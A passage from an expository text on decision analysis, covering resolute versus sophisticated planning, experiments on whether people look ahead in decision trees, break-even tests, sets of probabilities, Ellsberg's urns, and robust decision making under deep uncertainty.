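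The economist Mark Machina (1989) and the philosopher Edward McClennen (1990) defended people who stick to the original plan. They rejected the idea that a person should judge each subtree on its own. On their view, the 75% risk the player has already survived can still matter to the second choice.

In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks for another. She refuses because he has already had his chance. If she considered only what could still happen, she would have to keep tossing the coin forever.

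A defender of independence can reply that the tips of the tree are badly labeled. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat", and once the tree includes that difference, rollback gives the mother the right advice. Relabeling might also explain Kahneman and Tversky's results, if winning nothing feels worse after turning down a sure 3,000. But an analyst who can add any part of the history to an outcome can make almost any choice satisfy independence. Relabeling is convincing in the mother's case, because she plainly cares about fairness, but less so when the only evidence for the extra feeling is the choice it is supposed to explain.

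McClennen's argument was more practical. In Hey and Lotito's tree, the resolute player gets the gamble that all three players liked best at the start. But on reaching the second choice, that player prefers the sure £30 and has to turn it down for the sake of an earlier preference. Hey and Lotito wonder how people could make themselves do this. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, compare the resolute player to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens, but McClennen's player has nothing to enforce the plan. If a way to enforce it did exist, the analyst could draw it as another option at the start, and rollback would choose it when it was better than the alternatives.

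Sarin and Wakker object to the extra work for the analyst. If the value of one branch depends on the payoffs that other branches would have given, the analyst can no longer replace a subtree with a single number. The alternative is to compare whole strategies, and the tree with five decisions already had 2.1 billion of them.

### Do people look ahead?

Rollback also assumes that the decision maker will make the later choices as computed. Bone, Hey and Suckling (2006), in *Do People Plan?*, tested whether people even take those choices into account. Their subjects chose Up or Down, a computer made a 50–50 chance move, the subjects chose again, and a last 50–50 move decided the payoff. One tree had these payoffs, in pounds:

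| First choice | All payoffs | Average | Payoffs left after the best second choices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 8, 13, 16, 8, 6, 20, 6, 18 | 11.88 | 16, 8, 6, 20 | 12.50 |
| Down | 15, 17, 2, 4, 20, 8, 8, 0 | 9.25 | 15, 17, 20, 8 | 15.00 |

Down is better than Up for anyone who will choose sensibly later, whatever their attitude to risk, although Up looks better to someone who counts every payoff. With sensible later choices, the payoffs left after Down are 20, 17, 15 and 8, each at least as good as the corresponding payoff after Up (20, 16, 8 and 6).

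Each of the 55 people who played alone faced four such trees and received one payoff, chosen at random, in cash. They made the right second choice 97% of the time but the right first choice only 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Most apparently treated their own later choices as random, like the walker with the waterproof. Practice didn't help. Of the 55 people, 23 never made the right first choice, and only seven made it every time.

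Another 26 pairs split the two choices between them, with both players receiving the same payoff. The second players chose correctly 93% of the time, so the first players could safely have relied on their partners to choose well. Yet the first players made the right choice only 31% of the time. Another 45 people had to commit to their second choices when making the first, and still got only 33% of first choices right. Bone and colleagues suggest that committing early did little good because people named later choices only for the half of the tree they had picked, and so never had to work out what the other half was worth.

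*How Far Ahead Do People Plan?* (Hey and Knoll, 2006) found more planning than Bone and colleagues did. Hey and Knoll gave 92 people trees with three choices and 64 tips, designed so that people who looked two choices ahead, one choice ahead or not at all would tend to take different routes. They estimated that 58% planned to the end, 42% did not plan at all, and almost nobody looked just one choice ahead. Part of the difference may be because their subjects tried the same tree four times, while Bone and colleagues' subjects saw new payoffs each time.

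Looking ahead matters most for people whose preferences will change partway through. Hey and Lotito asked 50 students to bid for and then play 12 trees, including three like the one with the £30 and £50 prizes. They judged 25 to be naive, 20 resolute and five sophisticated. In Hey and Panaccione's experiment, 71 people divided €40 between two chance events, then divided whatever they had put on the winning event between two more. Resolute was the best-fitting description for 39 people, sophisticated for 16 and naive for nine. The other seven were "myopic", and made the first division as if there would be no second.

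These labels are uncertain because both teams inferred them from noisy choices. Hey and Panaccione could separate the best description from the others at the 5% significance level for only 36 people. Still, sophisticated players, who work backward from what they will actually do, were a minority in both experiments.

An analyst who doubts that a client will follow the plan should therefore value the later square by the choice the client will probably make, even if a better one is available. For example, if losing contract A would discourage the defense firm from bidding on B, bidding on A is worth only $15,000, and the firm should skip A and bid on B.

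## Using the method when probabilities or outcomes are unknown

Many decision makers, unlike the defense firm, can't put a number on every branch of their tree. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the policy research institute RAND, use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces affect one another, how likely the outcomes are, or how good or bad they would be. On a decision tree, these are the branches, the probabilities and the payoffs. Because disagreement is enough to meet this definition, a problem can be deeply uncertain even if everyone involved is sure of their own numbers. Kwakkel, Walker and Haasnoot (2016), in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, also define the term by what the parties to a decision do not know.

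Lempert and his coauthors trace the approach they want to replace, "predict-then-act", to Raiffa's 1968 book. They accept that it is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can know the chance of a revolution or a radical new technology over a century, and that people with a stake in the decision will choose the probabilities that favor their side. They add that the recommendations are reliable only if every assumption about the future turns out correct. That is too strong, because many recommendations stay the same despite large errors in the assumptions.

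### Break-even tests

The firm put its chance of winning contract A at 50%. If the chance is p instead, bidding on A is worth 40p + 15(1 − p) = 15 + 25p, in thousands of dollars, and skipping A is still worth 20, so bidding is better whenever p is above 0.2. One manager who puts the chance at 30% and another who puts it at 80% can agree to bid without agreeing on the chance. The same calculation works for the other probabilities.

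| Probability | Firm's estimate | Bidding on A stays best while it is |
|---|---|---|
| Winning A | 50% | above 20% |
| Winning B after losing A | 70% | above 40% |
| Winning B without having bid on A | 60% | below 75% |

Each row changes only one number, which can be misleading. If the three probabilities are really 40%, 55% and 65%, none of them crosses its limit, but bidding on A is worth only 20.5, less than the 22.5 from skipping it. The analyst should also try combinations of values that somebody believes, as Phillips did with the board of the British manufacturer.

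### Sets of probabilities

A break-even test doesn't help much if the break-even point is well inside the range that people find plausible. The analyst can then work with the whole set of probabilities that the decision maker cannot rule out. Huntley and Troffaes do this for the walker who may buy a newspaper for its forecast. They give the original probabilities a weight of 90% and let the other 10% follow any probabilities at all. A plan's lowest expected value is then 0.9 times its original expected value plus 0.1 times its worst payoff. Its highest expected value uses the best payoff instead of the worst.

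Buying the newspaper and following its forecast differs from simply taking the waterproof only when the forecast is dry and the walker leaves the waterproof behind. Leaving it behind gains 5 if the day is dry and loses 5 if it rains. Under the original probabilities, the average gain from following the newspaper was 1.2, before paying for it. That gain now lies between 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.58 and 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.58. Comparing the newspaper with leaving the waterproof at home gives the same range.

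The walker should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 0.58 and should not buy it if it costs more than 1.58. Between those prices, the method doesn't determine whether to buy it, and above 1.58 it doesn't determine whether to take the waterproof. Here both options remain acceptable after a small improvement to either, whereas any small improvement to one option would have broken the tie that the walker faced before.

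A walker who buys the newspaper should still follow it if the unknown part is below about 19%. Once the unknown part reaches that level, no price is low enough to make buying clearly right.

When rolling back with sets, the analyst can no longer write one number at each node. Instead, the analyst keeps every plan that isn't rejected at a decision node, combines these plans at the chance node before it, and compares the combinations one step earlier. Huntley and Troffaes checked whether this leads to the same plans as comparing the full list at the start, and found that it depends on the rule for rejecting options.

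| Rule | Options it keeps | Does working backward match the full list? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Those that no single alternative beats under every probability in the set | Yes |
| E-admissibility | Those that are best under at least one probability in the set | Yes |
| Interval dominance | Those whose highest expected value is no lower than any alternative's lowest | No |
| Maximin | Those with the highest worst-case expected value | No |

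The two positive results require every event on the tree to have a probability above zero throughout the set.

Maximality is slightly more lenient than E-admissibility. Suppose the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%, and a person can choose a bet that pays $100 if it rains, a bet that pays $100 if it stays dry, or $45 for certain. Whatever the probability, at least one bet is worth $50 or more, so the $45 is never the best option and fails E-admissibility. But neither bet is worth more than $45 under every probability, so the $45 passes maximality.

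Working backward with interval dominance can remove plans that a comparison of complete plans would keep, because ranges that don't overlap at a later choice can overlap after averaging. In Huntley and Troffaes's example, one option is worth exactly 1 and another between 2 and 3, so an analyst working backward removes the first. But suppose the choice comes up only half the time, and otherwise the decision maker gets something worth between 1 and 3. The plan with the first option is then worth between 1 and 2, and the plan with the second between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so comparing complete plans would keep both. Interval dominance is still useful as a quick first filter, because it never removes a plan that maximality would keep.

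Sets of probabilities sometimes give a definite answer. Huntley and Troffaes also analyze an oil wildcatter who can drill for $70,000, with the oil worth nothing, $120,000 or $270,000, and who can first test the site for $10,000. After the worst test result, the probabilities are too vague to show whether drilling is a good idea. But not drilling at that point would save at most about $2,100, averaged over all the test results. This is less than the test costs, so the wildcatter should drill without it. Working backward required comparing at most three plans at a time, instead of all ten at once.

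If the set of probabilities is wide, the method eliminates few plans, and the lists grow too long for the analyst to handle. Huntley and Troffaes also point out that maximality and E-admissibility can allow someone to pay for information that seems irrelevant, and that only the decision maker's own resolve binds them to the chosen plan.

### Planning for the worst case

Maximin nearly always picks one option, so it avoids long lists, but it has a more serious problem with rollback. Suppose a bet wins 1.2 if a fair coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails, so its expected value is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. Before deciding whether to bet, the player will learn whether the fair coin matched a second coin, which is tossed separately and whose chance of heads could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9.

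If the coins matched, the chance that the fair coin landed heads equals the second coin's chance of heads. If they didn't match, it is 1 minus that chance. Either way, it could be as low as 0.1, so the bet's worst-case value is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.78. A maximin player who works backward therefore refuses the bet after either answer and ends up with nothing. Yet accepting the bet regardless of the answer is worth 0.1 under every probability in the set. The player would pay up to 0.1 not to hear the answer, although free information can never hurt someone who maximizes expected utility.

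Maximality handles this tree better. It allows either betting or refusing after each answer, but at the start it rules out never betting, because always betting beats it under every probability.

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a repair for maximin in 2003. In the original set, a 0.1 chance of heads after a match is paired with a 0.9 chance after a mismatch, and the two average out to a fair coin. Epstein and Schneider require the set to contain every combination of the later probabilities, including 0.1 after both a match and a mismatch. The bet's worst case is then −0.78 from the start, so the player turns it down in advance and has no reason to change plans later. However, the player must treat a coin known to be fair as if it might land heads only one time in ten. The enlarged set also depends on what the player is going to hear, so the same player would take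 the bet if there were no announcement about the second coin.

### Ellsberg's urns and Raiffa's coin

A well-known example supports people who dislike unknown probabilities. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described two urns of 100 balls each, one with 50 red and 50 black, and the other with red and black in an unknown ratio. A correct bet on the color of the ball drawn wins $100. Ellsberg reported that most people don't care which color they bet on, but prefer the known urn for either color. No probabilities fit these choices, because red and black would both have to be less likely in the unknown urn than in the known one, and their probabilities must add up to 1 in each urn. The choices therefore violate Savage's axioms, since Savage had shown that anyone who obeys them acts as if maximizing expected utility with a single set of subjective probabilities.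 According to Ellsberg, Raiffa concluded that people needed more drill in the axioms.

Raiffa also published a reply in 1961. A player who may choose the color can toss a fair coin and bet on red after heads and black after tails. This wins half the time whatever the unknown urn contains, just as a bet on the known urn does. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, strengthen the argument by putting 49 white and 51 red balls in the known urn. Betting on white then wins 49% of the time, while tossing a coin to choose between the unknown urn's two colors, green and yellow, wins 50% of the time.

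The player must be free to choose the color, and Ellsberg had been careful not to let people choose both the color and the urn at once. He conceded in a footnote that a coin might change people's answers if they could choose both, as in some of Raiffa's experiments with students. In a classroom exercise of this form, from *Foundations and Tools for Operations Research and the Management Sciences*, Raiffa asks students to pick a color for either urn and name the most they would pay to play each one.

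The player must also stick to the result of the toss. Once the coin lands heads, the player holds an ordinary bet on an unknown urn, which the player wanted to avoid. Kuzmics and his coauthors note that such a player would want to toss again, and might keep tossing and end up betting on white.

As with the ice-cream vendor's weather and crowd, the order of the two events matters to anyone who judges by worst cases. If the tree shows the ball being drawn before the coin is tossed, the coin gives a 50% chance of winning whether the ball is green or yellow, so the worst case is 50%. If the tree shows the toss first, the player faces a bet on green after heads and a bet on yellow after tails. The worst case for each bet is a zero chance of winning, so the coin looks useless. Raiffa's argument persuades only people who already think that the order shouldn't matter, or who know that the toss will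 come after the draw.

Kuzmics and colleagues tested the argument by letting each person make a single bet. Some people were also offered an option in which a third party would toss a coin after the draw and the experimenter would then place the bet for them. Some people in each group watched two short videos, one for each way of looking at the toss. Without the option, 45% bet on white after the standard description and 58% after both videos, a rise that could easily be due to chance. With the option, 37% bet on white after the standard description and 23% after both videos. The gap between the two groups that saw both videos, 58% against 23%, was far too large to be due to chance, though the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. Many people seem to accept Raiffa's reasoning when someone else will toss the coin, but not when they have to imagine the toss themselves.

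Savage did not answer Ellsberg in print. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, found from Savage's letters that he never denied deliberately breaking his own axioms when faced with Ellsberg's urns. He was willing to consider a revised theory if his critics could supply one in full mathematical detail, but they could not do so at the time.

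Raiffa defended the use of rough probabilities. He recalled the complaint that it was wrong to build a logical structure on such poor judgments, to which Savage had answered, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." The void was an analysis that used no judgment at all. To improve such judgments, Raiffa asked experts the same question in different ways, warned them that their answers would conflict, and had them reconsider the conflicting answers.

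### Missing branches and extreme payoffs

Asking better questions can improve the probabilities on a tree, but it can't supply the value of a branch that nobody drew. Lempert and colleagues argue that any finite model of the distant future may omit the factor that proves decisive, and that experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised.

The two-contract tree shows how much a small omission can matter. Bidding on A was worth $7,500 more than skipping it. Suppose that bidding also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an extra $7.5 million loss, perhaps from a lawsuit. This lowers its expected value by $7,500, which cancels the advantage. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the firm should clearly still bid, but if it is one in a hundred, bidding is much worse than skipping the contract. The choice therefore depends on the probability the firm knows least about, since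 it would need a record of about 3,000 similar contracts without such a loss to be 95% confident that the chance is below one in a thousand. Using utilities makes the problem worse, because the firm's utility curve stopped at a loss of $20,000 and so gives no value for a loss this large.

The analyst can add a catch-all branch for "something else". Its probability and payoff are both guesses, but the analyst can again look for the break-even point. If there is a 5% chance that something unforeseen follows the bid on A, bidding is still better than skipping as long as the average loss from those unforeseen outcomes is below $122,500. At 1%, the limit is $722,500. The firm may find it easier to judge whether a surprise could cost that much than to imagine every surprise. This test assumes that nothing unforeseen follows from skipping A, which the firm should check.

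A catch-all branch leaves out what the firm could do next, because the firm can't plan a response to an event it hasn't thought of. Once it identifies the event, it can redraw the tree. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that a person who discovers a new possibility should keep the probabilities of the old ones in the same proportion. Suppose the firm realizes that the government might cancel contract A, and puts the chance at 10%. The chances of winning and losing then each drop from 50% to 45%. After a cancellation, bidding on B would be worth 10, assuming a 60% chance of winning it. Bidding on A is then worth 0.45 × 40 + 0.45 × 15 + 0.1 × 10 = 25.75, still more than 20.

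Sometimes the expected value never converges as branches are added. Suppose there is also a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $75 million, a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of losing $750 million, and so on. Each new branch lowers the expected value by another $7,500, so the answer depends on how many branches the analyst includes. Capping losses solves the mathematical problem. If the firm is worth $50 million and can't lose more than that, the expected loss converges to about $13,000. But the result now depends on the cap, and other people may bear any losses above it.

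The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate change may be a real case of this kind, because the chance of more extreme warming might shrink too slowly to offset the greater harm it would do. William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on special assumptions, including that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

### Planning without agreed probabilities

Robust decision making starts from a list of possible strategies, the uncertain factors, one or more models connecting them, and the measures by which different people would judge the results. It doesn't need probabilities at the start. A computer runs each strategy through hundreds to millions of scenarios, and the analysts look for a strategy that does reasonably well in most of them. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), who recommend this method, contrast it in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*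 with using models to describe a single best-estimate future.

The two contracts can serve as a small example. A strategy's regret in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best strategy for that scenario.

| Scenario | Value of bidding on A | Value of skipping A | Regret from bidding | Regret from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's estimates | 27.5 | 20 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 10% chance of winning A | 17.5 | 20 | 2.5 | 0 |
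| 80% chance of winning A | 35 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Chances of 40%, 55% and 65%, as above | 20.5 | 22.5 | 2 | 0 |

Bidding on A is the robust choice because its regret is never more than 2.5, but this result depends on which scenarios the analyst includes. If the analyst adds one in which the firm loses the extra $7.5 million, the regret from bidding becomes by far the largest number in the table. Not bidding for that reason would mean basing the whole decision on a remote disaster. If the analyst instead excludes the scenario as too unlikely, that is a judgment of probability, which a decision analyst would prefer to state explicitly.

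In their 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues applied the method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. They found that no fixed policy was robust. The most promising strategy set an environmental target but relaxed it if the cost grew too high. They then looked for the futures in which this strategy did worst, and compared its expected regret there with that of the best alternative. This comparison brought probabilities back in at the end of the analysis, as a kind of break-even test. The study was a demonstration in which RAND experts stood in for the people with a stake in such a decision.

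RAND analysts later used the method for the US Bureau of Reclamation's 2012 study of the Colorado River. They found that the lower part of the basin was vulnerable to shortages if the river's flow averaged less than about 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than about 13 million during an eight-year drought. Water managers could use this result without agreeing on how likely such a drought was.

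Adaptive pathways is a related method for decisions that unfold over decades. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would no longer be good enough, such as a certain rise in sea level, and map the measures that could replace it. The resulting plan has a first step, later options and warning signs for switching between them. Britain's Environment Agency used this approach in its 2012 plan for protecting London and the Thames Estuary from floods. In a 2023 update, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defenses upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

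Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, still argues that methods based on prediction can undermine trust and hinder good decisions. This argument is most convincing when the parties distrust each other's forecasts, because a single expected value then hides their disagreement. Decision analysts can answer that a tree can show the disagreement if they try each party's numbers in turn, as Phillips did.

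Rollback already allows for adapting later, and it can also show what an option is worth. In Magee's undiscounted example, being able to expand the small plant was worth $160,000 if early demand was high. A pathways map would show that the firm could expand and what to watch for, but not how much the firm should pay to keep that option open. To work that out, the firm needs at least a rough probability that demand will stay high.
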